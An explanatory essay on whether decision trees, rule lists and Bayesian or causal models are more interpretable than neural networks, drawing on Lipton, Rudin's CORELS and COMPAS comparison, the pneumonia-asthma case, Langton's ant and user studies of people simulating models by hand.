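# Are decision trees and probabilistic models more interpretable than neural networks?

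## Three kinds of model and three senses of understanding

In machine learning, interpretability is how well a person can understand a model. A model here is a procedure, usually fitted to data by an algorithm, that turns an input such as a loan application into an output such as "grant" or "refuse". Banks, hospitals and courts use such models, and people affected by the decisions often want to know how they were made. Researchers commonly call decision trees, rule lists and causal networks interpretable because a person can follow each step from input to output. They call neural networks black boxes because these consist of very many numbers whose meaning nobody wrote down. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, conclude that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models.

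That sorting is based on one kind of understanding, the ability to follow a model's steps. A person may also want to know what the model's variables refer to in the world, or to predict what the model will do with a new case.

### One loan rule, written three ways

Suppose a bank checks whether an applicant's income is high (1) or low (0) and whether the applicant has existing debt (1) or none (0). The bank grants a loan if income is high and there is no debt.

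A decision tree is a sequence of questions about the input, where each answer leads to another question or a final output. The bank's tree starts with "Is income high?" A no leads to refusal, and a yes leads to "Is there debt?", where a yes leads to refusal and a no to approval. One applicant's questions and answers form a path.

A Bayesian network is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, with a probability table for each variable. Here one arrow runs from income to loan and another from debt to loan, and the table for "loan" gives the probability that the bank grants the loan for each combination of income and debt. The bank's decision is deterministic, so every entry is 0 or 1. A causal model is a Bayesian network whose arrows also represent causes, so it also covers what happens when somebody changes a variable from outside. The difference matters when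 income and debt are correlated. A network with an arrow from income to debt can fit the bank's records as well as one with that arrow reversed, but as causal models the two give different predictions about what would happen to people's incomes if a charity paid off their debts.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. A single unit is enough for this rule. It subtracts debt and 0.5 from income and outputs yes if the result is above zero.

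| Income | Debt | Path through the tree | Probability of a loan | Income − debt − 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | low income | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | low income | 0 | −1.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | high income, no debt | 1 | 0.5 | grant |
| 1 | 1 | high income, debt | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |

Anyone can read all three of these small models, but each gets harder to read as it grows. With twenty yes-or-no facts instead of two, a full tree has 1,048,576 endings and a full probability table has as many rows, while a single unit has only 21 numbers. Readability therefore depends on more than the type of model. These counts don't show that neural networks are the most readable, because a single unit can express only some rules and working networks combine many thousands of units.

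### Traceability, grounding and predictive understanding

A model is traceable if a person can follow every step by which it turns an input into an output. In principle this is true of anything that runs on a computer, since a person could do the same arithmetic by hand, but a billion multiplications at one per second would take about 32 years. A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output for a given input by hand in a reasonable time.

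Grounding is the match between a variable inside the model, or its label, and the thing in the world it is meant to represent. The question "Is there debt?" may rely on a credit file two years out of date. If the labels were replaced with "A" and "B", a reader could still follow every step without learning that the model is about loans. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells a medical case where a mismatch could have killed people. A model of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Their risk was lower in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The output labelled "risk" therefore meant risk under the usual treatment, and a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away from patients with asthma.

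Predictive understanding is the ability to predict what a model will do on inputs you haven't examined, without running it. Knowing that nobody with debt gets a loan is a small part of this understanding, because you can use it to predict the model's decision for half the rows of the table.

Lipton's influential paper breaks the word "interpretable" into several properties that a model can have or lack separately. Simulatability, in Lipton's strictest sense, means that a person can consider the entire model at once and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A tree's size can mean either the number of nodes in the whole tree or the length of the path that a single input takes, and the first can grow much faster than the second. A clerk with the twenty-fact tree would need at most twenty questions to deal with an applicant, and would never read the whole tree. Lipton admits that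 "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the range of plausible limits spans only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton therefore denies that linear models (weighted sums of the inputs), rule sets or decision trees are interpretable in themselves, since a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might pick out patients whose diastolic blood pressure is above 150. Decomposability is close to grounding but weaker, because an intuitive explanation can be wrong. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who sees only one version of the model can easily think of an explanation that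 fits its weight.

Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Explanation after the fact offers a text, a picture or a list of similar past cases without showing how the model works. Such explanations can mislead. In one system Lipton discusses, one model chooses the actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, produces reasons for them. Those reasons can be plausible without describing how the first model chose. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a specific definition first.

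A definition of interpretability still needs a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists, and then present an algorithm that finds better models within that class, without having to check the declaration. They called for experiments with people, ideally experts doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and otherwise lay people doing a simplified one. They thought measures that involve no people, such as the size of a tree, make most sense after experiments with people have validated them.

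Two of their simplified tasks fit the loan example. In forward simulation, the participant gets an explanation and an input and has to work out the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output (a refusal, say) and has to say what would have to change to reverse it. Forward simulation can measure two abilities, though. A participant who can see the tree can pass by following its branches, but one who has to answer after the experimenter removes it needs some general grasp of how it behaves.

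In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024), a philosopher at the University of Bern, tries to say what that general grasp consists of. Räz asks how a person can understand which outputs go with which inputs in the function a model computes, setting aside the model's inner workings and its fit to the world. One criterion, which is close to predictive understanding, comes from the philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who consider a representation intelligible to the extent that someone can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating.

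Linear models and small trees both do well by this standard, for different reasons. In a linear model, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so a person who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. In the sum "income − debt − 0.5", debt lowers the total by one whatever the income. Knowing how a tree behaves for some inputs doesn't tell a person how it behaves for the rest. Someone who studied only low-income applicants, for whom debt makes no difference to the outcome, would not learn that debt decides every other case. People understand a tree by seeing how its questions divide up all the possible inputs, which they can do only while the tree is small. A tree of unlimited size can reproduce any finite set of data exactly, however complex. So Räz, like Lipton, holds that trees are not interpretable in themselves.

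Lipton called the term "interpretability" ill-defined, but Räz disagrees. Mathematical proofs also use very different methods, and mathematicians can still check each one by clear standards. For Räz, interpretability comes in degrees and varies along four dimensions: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the response to a single input can be, and how much the inputs interact. Deep neural networks do badly on all four, so the usual preference for a small tree has a real basis. But Räz concedes that the dimensions trade off against each other and yield no single ranking. They do not settle whether a tree with a million leaves is easier to understand than a compact network that does the same job.

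### Tracing a model is running it by hand

A person who traces a model does the computer's calculation by hand and gets the same result, one output for one input. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million different applicants. At a minute each, tracing them all would take two years without a break, and with thirty facts it would take two thousand years. The result would be a list of outputs that the computer could have printed.

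Tracing one path through a decision tree can yield a rule for many applicants. If the path has two questions, the rule covers everyone who gives those two answers, whatever the other eighteen facts are, which is 262,144 of the possible applicants. A hand calculation through a neural network usually yields one output and no rule. This is an advantage of trees, but each further question on the path halves the number of applicants covered, and a path that uses all twenty questions covers only one.

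How little the steps can reveal about the behaviour is clearest in a system that has nothing to do with loans. Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Chris Langton introduced in 1986, moves on an endless grid of white and black squares. Its whole rule fits in two lines:

- On a white square, turn right, flip the square to black and move forward one square.
- On a black square, turn left, flip the square to white and move forward one square.

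A child can trace the ant's path. On an all-white grid, the ant makes fairly symmetrical patterns for about 500 steps, then wanders in apparent disorder. According to *Dynamics of Langton's ant allowed to periodically go straight* (2018), the disorder ends after 9,977 steps. The ant then forever repeats a 104-step cycle that moves it two squares diagonally each time, which mathematicians call the highway. Nothing in the rule's two lines suggests the highway. Knowing the rule, in the mathematician Ian Stewart's phrase, "predicts everything but explains nothing". He remarked that the only rigorous way then available to derive the highway was to write out the ten thousand or so steps (Stewart (1997), in *Travels with my Ant*, a public lecture).

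Other starting patterns seem to end the same way. In the simulations in *Ants on the highway* (2024), the disorder mostly lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, and no run has contradicted the conjecture that the ant always builds a highway if the number of black squares at the start is finite. Nobody had proved the conjecture by June 2026, according to *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026). Knowing how one ant behaves also doesn't help much in predicting what similar ants will do. Stewart compares two three-colour ants whose rules differ in a single turn. One builds a highway within 150 steps, and the other was still in disorder after 150 million. *Sideways on the highways* (Lutfalla, 2025) presents two ants with more colours that build highways from some finite starting patterns but settle into different behaviour when they start from others.

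Some facts about the ant do yield to thought alone. Stewart gives a short proof that it can never stay inside a bounded region:

1. A bounded region has finitely many arrangements of colours, position and heading, so an ant that stayed inside would have to repeat one. Its motion is reversible, so it would then go round the same cycle for ever and visit each square on its route infinitely often.
2. Each step turns the ant by 90 degrees, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. It therefore always enters a given square horizontally, or always vertically.
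3. Take a visited square whose neighbours above and to the right the ant never visits, and suppose the ant enters it horizontally. It must come in from the left and leave downwards. That is a right turn, so the square was white, and it is now black.
4. On the next visit the ant comes in from the left again, turns left, and moves up into the square it was never supposed to visit. Vertical entry leads to a similar contradiction.

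The proof covers every possible start without a simulation. Recognising the highway similarly lets us use simple arithmetic to predict that, once it has begun, the ant will be about 19,000 rows and 19,000 columns away after a million steps. Both predictions rely on a general fact about the ant's behaviour, which somebody had to find in addition to the rule.

A sceptic can object that all this rests on present ignorance, since someone may yet find a proof about the highway. A character raises this objection in an earlier magazine column by Stewart, *The Ultimate in Anty-Particles* (1994), and the reply is that a consequence explains something only once somebody has made it explicit. *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, by Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, establishes a harder limit by showing how to lay out black and white squares so that the ant's route computes any given logic circuit. Deciding whether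 the ant ever reaches a certain square is therefore at least as hard as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit. For infinite starting patterns, some questions about the ant have no general method of solution.

The ant rereads its own marks endlessly, whereas a loan applicant passes through a decision tree once and comes out after a fixed number of questions. The difficulty with a tree is the number of branches. But in both cases, a person can read a complete, readable statement of the steps and still be unable to say what the system will do.

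People can also predict some of a system's behaviour without understanding its internals. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) quotes Alan Turing's 1950 remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it but may still, to some extent, predict its behaviour.

### Where tracing is enough

Some purposes only require understanding one answer at a time. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish global interpretability, which means knowing what patterns are present in general, from local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan. In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton explains that a rejected applicant may want to make a stronger application next time or to contest a flawed premise in the hope of overturning the decision. If the bank's decision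 tree rejected the applicant at the question about debt, but the applicant paid off the debt last year, the path through the tree shows which answer to correct and what the model will output after the correction.

People can also use small trees without a computer. Bau's example is START, a tree for emergencies with many casualties that ambulance crews can memorise and apply in seconds. Because the path through a small tree is readable, other people can check it for a wrong entry in the data or a rule that should not be there, such as one that lowers the priority of patients with asthma. Large neural networks offer much less of this. A clerk could spend 32 years redoing the billion multiplications behind a refusal and confirm that the computer had calculated correctly, but would still have no premise for the applicant to dispute.

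## A short rule list for predicting rearrest

Anyone who has read a four-line model can predict its output for any person. One such model predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will face a new criminal charge within two years. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, derived it from the records of 6,907 people with an algorithm called CORELS. A rule list is a decision tree in which the first rule that fits a person settles the output. Paraphrased, this one runs:

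1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three previous offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A 22-year-old woman with two previous offences doesn't fit rule 1 but does fit rule 2, so the list predicts a new charge. If her record stays the same, the prediction changes to no new charge when she turns 23. A reader can also see how the list treats whole groups. It never predicts a new charge for anyone over 22 with three or fewer previous offences, and it always predicts one for men aged 18 to 20, even those with no previous offences. A defence lawyer could find the rule about young men in a few seconds and might well object to it.

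Older algorithms build such lists greedily, adding whichever rule helps most at the time. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus 0.005 for each rule. With about 6,200 people in the training data, an extra rule has to correct more than 31 predictions to lower the score. CORELS chooses from about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These allow 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five, so it has to rule out most lists without examining them.

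Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33.5% of people wrong, for a score of 0.350. An unfinished list has two rules that already give wrong outputs for 34.5% of everyone in the data. Its score can't fall below 0.355, because later rules don't apply to people the earlier rules have already classified, and each new rule adds to the penalty. CORELS therefore discards every list that begins with those two rules. Once it has examined or discarded all the possibilities, it has proved that no list made from the same conditions has a lower score than the best one it found. This took less than a minute on the Florida data, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). The proof covers only the training data, so the list's accuracy on other people has to be tested.

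Courts in the United States already used a commercial score for this purpose. COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret, rates defendants from 1 to 10 using more than 130 items, including how often they have moved house and whether a parent ever went to prison. Angelino and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge and compared COMPAS with the rule lists in ten rounds, each time holding back a different tenth of the data for testing. The rule lists were right about 66.5% of people and COMPAS about 66.0%. The standard deviation across rounds was almost two percentage points, much larger than that difference, so the result is a tie. Both methods were wrong about a third of people, though they did better than a model that always predicted "no", which would have been right about 54% of the time because 46% of the people did face a new charge.

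COMPAS is an easy benchmark. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks its documentation shows that people could interpret it if the company published the model. Angelino and colleagues ran a better test by comparing the rule list with eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy, but they did not include a neural network.

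The four lines of the list alone can't show a reader that its errors differ by race. The list doesn't mention race, and CORELS left race out even when it was one of the available conditions. Yet both the list and COMPAS wrongly predict a new charge much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

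### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin, who also worked on CORELS, criticises the common practice among companies of keeping a complicated model and adding a simpler one to explain it. Rudin argues that if the simpler model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten. It can also match the original's outputs for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

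This argument works against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A partial explanation can be true, like the statement that the bank in the loan example never lends to anyone with debt. Rudin objects that partial explanations often leave out what matters. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that a neural network relied on. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for a single photograph of a dog.

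Rudin's next premise is that a more interpretable model need not be less accurate, although many researchers assume it must be. Rudin holds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past offences. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well on the data, and one won a prize. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

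Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and suggests banning black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The rule list also leaves less room for typing errors, because it needs only three entries. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

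### Many good models, and probably a simple one

Rudin argues that these ties occur because many data sets have a very large number of good models. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest in that class.

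They then show when this set must contain a simple model. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one with nearly the same outputs, and that a small change in outputs changes the error only slightly. If the set of good models is large enough to include every model whose outputs are that close to those of some complex model, it also includes the simple one.

A calculation with random draws shows why the share of good models matters. If one in every 100 complex models is good and 500 simple models are scattered among them at random, the chance that none of the 500 is good is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1%. If only one in 100,000 is good, almost certainly none of the 500 will be. Semenova and colleagues work through a similar example, but admit that nobody chooses simple models at random and that nobody can measure the set that matters most, the models that will do well on future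 data. They suggest running several different algorithms first. If these perform about equally well, a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) adds that the argument depends on noise. Two defendants can have the same age and record, yet only one may face a new charge. No model that uses only age and record can predict both outcomes correctly, so a complex model has little advantage over a simple one. By contrast, a photograph of a chair contains enough information to identify the chair. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate on problems with little noise, including those involving images and language.

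Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. In seven of the ten rounds, CORELS produced the list above or an equivalent one. In the other three, it added a rule predicting a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three previous offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two previous offences would therefore depend on which tenth of the data the researchers had held back. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But it also means that even a reader who fully understands one list can't assume that its rules describe why people reoffend. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are not causal and that nobody should use them to make policy.

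### How readers found the asthma rule

The pneumonia case that Lipton retells is the best evidence that reading a model can warn people how it will behave in new conditions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the original project. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard model based on a weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

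A less accurate system learned readable rules from the same data, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team took this rule to the doctors at its next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real and reflected extra treatment, since hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

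A hospital that relied on the model for admissions would have sent new patients with asthma home. Testing the model on held-out patients would not have revealed this danger, because those patients had received the same intensive care. A more accurate model would only have reproduced the pattern more closely. Collecting better data would have been unethical, as Caruana (2017) notes in a talk. Doctors would have had to withhold care from people with asthma to see how many died.

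The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have corrected this, for example by removing asthma from the data, but it decided against using the networks because they might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that anyone could change.

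Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a model that has one curve for each feature and adds up the points from all the curves. The curve for age shows how many points each age adds to the risk score. Another version of the model also includes a few heat maps, each for a pair of features. They also tested the same methods on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

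| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Sum of curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Sum of curves, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On these two problems, the readable curves matched or beat the unreadable forests. They also showed the asthma pattern again, and an expert could remove it by deleting or redrawing one graph. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain had the same suspicious slope, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero for any rate in that range because they considered it normal.

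The rule didn't explain why asthma should lower risk. Doctors saw what would go wrong because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. In a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the same model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under normal care. It needs repair only if somebody uses it to decide on that care. Readers can't tell from the curves alone whether the output is right, because that depends on how the model is used.

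Anyone could also have tested the neural network for this fault by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the outputs, but they would have had to suspect asthma first. Readers of the rule could find the fault without suspecting it. With 46 features there are 1,035 pairs to test, and many more combinations of three or more. Readers caught one serious error and suspected others, but the case can't show how many they missed, and experiments have found that people using a transparent model can overlook its mistakes.

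### Where readable models struggle

The second hospital problem had 3,956 features, and the resulting model had more than 4,000 graphs and heat maps. Caruana and colleagues looked at only the six that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. That can help a doctor with one patient, but it is much closer to tracing than to reading the whole model. A pattern like the asthma one could go unnoticed among the thousands of other graphs.

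Short models also depend on people having already defined meaningful inputs. Somebody had to decide what counts as a previous offence before CORELS could use the number of offences in a rule. An image consists only of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of a single pixel would be meaningless. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A reader can see which sparrow's head counted in the decision, but nobody can work out the similarities by hand, because a neural network computes them.

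Better algorithms have narrowed the old accuracy gap on tables of data. Rudin argues that decision trees got their reputation for mediocre accuracy from CART, a greedy algorithm from 1984, and that computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. But Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, say that methods for finding optimal trees typically scale poorly to large data sets and often need someone to divide continuous features such as age into bands first. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets, also found that methods that explicitly keep models small take significantly longer to train.

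Upadhya and Cohen's alternative is a tree whose questions can each use a curve. An ordinary question tests whether one feature is above a threshold, so a tree that treats the young and the old alike, but the middle-aged differently, needs two questions about age. A single question with a curve can make this distinction. In their demonstration, two such questions replace six ordinary ones. The tree is smaller, but some of the complexity has moved into the questions, and a question whose curve crosses the threshold twenty times would still count as one.

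Neural networks have also improved on tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a network designed to be interpretable that was more accurate than standard interpretable models on nearly all the data sets tested. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) report in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* that the best results now come from large, opaque networks. They changed the last layer of such networks so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes in the training data, and accuracy stayed the same on 55 data sets. A user can now see how much each past case counted, but the earlier layers that determine those weights are still opaque. These results are hard to reconcile with Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems. But they don't contradict the weaker claim that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability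 isn't inevitable.

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, accept a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability and let the user choose the balance. Their tree handles the easy cases itself and passes the hard ones to a black box. Passing on more cases makes the combination more accurate but leaves fewer predictions that anyone can explain. They tested this on photographs of birds. A neural network first turns each picture into concepts that people understand, and the tree then uses up to eight questions about those concepts. The combination was as accurate as a system that used a network with 60,000 parameters in place of the tree. The tree classified 57% of the pictures itself. For these, the path through the tree fully determines the output once the concepts are fixed, though some of the questions on the path may be unnecessary. For the other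 43%, the path shows only why the tree passed the picture to the black box.

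## A thousand people run a tree, a regression and a neural network by hand

Experiments can test whether people find decision trees easier to follow than neural networks. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. They analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had really tried.

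Each model turned two, three or five numbers into a yes or a no. Slack and colleagues generated the data themselves and gave the inputs only labels like "a", "b" and "c", so nobody could answer from knowledge of loans or medicine. The tree appeared as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, participants used a worksheet to multiply each input by its weight, add up the results, convert the total to a probability with a formula, and answer yes if the probability was at least 0.5. The network used the same kind of worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer. The paper's text describes a single layer of three units between input and output, but the worksheet printed in it has two such layers, which require 18 multiplications when there are two inputs.

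The second task changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could see their earlier working for the regression and the network, but had no blanks for a new calculation. In the printed example, "a" falls from −85 to −89, and a participant could find the network's new output without redoing the tedious sums. In the first calculation, all three units in the second layer came out negative, so the network replaced them with zero, which led to a no. Lowering "a" makes two of those units more negative and doesn't affect the third, so the answer is still no. A participant who noticed this had understood a little about how the network behaves near that input.

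Half the correct answers were "yes", and half the changes reversed the output. People who guessed, or who always repeated the model's first output, would therefore be right about 50% of the time.

| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
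| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People did clearly better on both tasks with the tree than with the regression or the network. They did significantly better with the regression than with the network on the changed input, but not on the first input. Their 54% score with the network on the changed input was not significantly better than guessing. Slack and colleagues multiplied every p-value by 28 to correct for the number of tests they had considered. Without this strict correction, the p-value would be about 0.03, so participants may have been able to predict the network's output slightly better than chance.

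The scores for the first input also overstate how many people could work out the answer. If everyone either worked it out or tossed a coin, only about 54% of people worked out the tree's output, 27% the regression's and 20% the network's. Of the people who were right about the tree's first output, 83% were also right about the changed input, compared with 61% for the network. But many of the people who were right about the network's first output had probably guessed it.

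### Counting operations

Lipton points out that a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact network. Comparing the two requires a measure of difficulty that applies to both. Slack and colleagues tried the operation count, the number of elementary steps a computer takes to process one input. Each question in a tree takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. In their example, an input that reaches its answer after five questions takes 17 operations, and another input that goes through ten questions in the same tree takes 32. For a regression or a network, the count is the same for every input.

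Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would take longer and be less accurate on models with a higher operation count. Time did rise with the count, but accuracy fell clearly only for trees. The regressions and networks may have covered too narrow a range of counts to show a trend, or some participants may never have understood the worksheets. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on them. But no other model in the study took that many operations, and the counts for regressions and networks did not overlap. The experiment therefore can't show whether people failed because the models were networks or because the calculations were long.

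The layouts also differed. The tree was a flow chart, which takes no arithmetic to read, while the worksheets for the regression and the network ended with a formula that many people had to type into a search engine. They could have skipped this step, because the probability is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, which is the test that the single unit in the loan example uses. Some of the mistakes on the regression and the network may have come from calculating the formula.

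The study supports the claim that people run small trees more reliably than small networks when both are presented in these ways. It did not compare a huge tree with a compact network, and its test of predictive understanding was limited because the changed input was always close to one the participant had just worked through.

Some researchers now use counts like this one instead of experiments with people. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small models to imitate large neural networks that choose actions in a game or for a robot. They rewrote the small models as plain sequences of sums and comparisons. They then measured how long each took to choose an action, as a stand-in for the work of following one decision, and how many bytes it filled, as a stand-in for the work of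 reading it all. Trees were faster than networks, but networks could take up fewer bytes. This fits Lipton's distinction between the length of one path and the size of the whole tree. It is less certain that these measures track human success, because Slack and colleagues found a clear link between operations and accuracy only for trees.

Such counts can also leave out the hard part. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) presents a system that plays the video game Seaquest with two to four rules and at most three checks per decision, compared with 16 rules and about 24 checks for an earlier system. But the counts cover only the rules that choose among skills, such as ways of moving, and not the neural networks that carry out those skills.

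### Tables, rule sets and shorter formulas

A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each, like the table of loan applicants earlier, and can express exactly the same model as a tree. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared tables with trees and rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that users in that credit-scoring experiment preferred decision tables and answered more accurately with them than with the other formats. It also cites a 1992 study of games in which people preferred trees to tables. The best format seems to depend on the task, even among models usually called interpretable.

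Lage and colleagues used a single format, decision sets (collections of if-then rules), and varied its complexity. Participants recommended meals or medicines to aliens in an invented world, so they had no prior knowledge to draw on. For example, an alien who is grumpy on a rainy day might want dairy products or vegetables. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied the number of lines from two to ten, the number of new concepts from one to five, and how often the same condition appeared. They recruited 900 people for six experiments but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

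New concepts slowed people down most, each adding about six seconds to a correct answer, compared with about one second for each extra line. Repeating a condition made no significant difference. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled it out. The researchers had expected names to help, but they may have slowed readers by making them look in two places.

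None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants had passed a practice test and knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they probably took longer over the harder rules instead of making more mistakes. But they were less accurate when asked whether a change to one observation would alter the result than when asked to work out a recommendation. In Slack's experiment, the changed input was no harder than the first one for trees. The results may differ because Slack's participants had already worked out the original output, whereas these participants had to apply the rules to both the old and the new observations.

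A different problem with making a model shorter is that its predictions can change. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with a formula that predicts loan defaults by multiplying 42 features, each raised to its own power. Anyone can inspect the formula, but it is tedious to read. They turned it into a rule with seven features that keeps only the direction of each effect, such as "more time since the last payment means more risk". Finance professionals and AI researchers found the simplified forms more readable, though the two groups preferred different ones. Across four data sets, simpler rules could still classify well even when they no longer ranked people in the same order as the original. Somebody who learns such a rule may therefore still mispredict the original formula's results.

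### Other comparisons of trees and networks

Several smaller experiments support Slack and colleagues' findings about trees and networks. In the driving study in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), people worked out the acceleration and lane changes chosen by a tree more accurately and quickly than those chosen by a neural network. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) reports a survey with 35 responses, in which people also gave more correct answers with trees but were faster with them in only one of two comparisons. In the study for *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants rated a tree and a rule list as easier to use than a neural network, even though the network had been simplified for them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they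 said they would have given up. The agreement between these studies is hard to dismiss, although all three papers promote new kinds of tree, so the researchers had a stake in the result.

The reader's background also matters. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports an experiment with 231 people, who predicted an agent's decisions better from a tree than from a written description. But participants with little computing experience did better with one version of the description than with the tree.

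Asking people how explainable they find a model can give a different result from testing how well they understand it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) describes a study by Bell and colleagues in which people found a black box just as explainable as a linear regression and a decision tree. The large amount of information in the interpretable models may have confused the participants.

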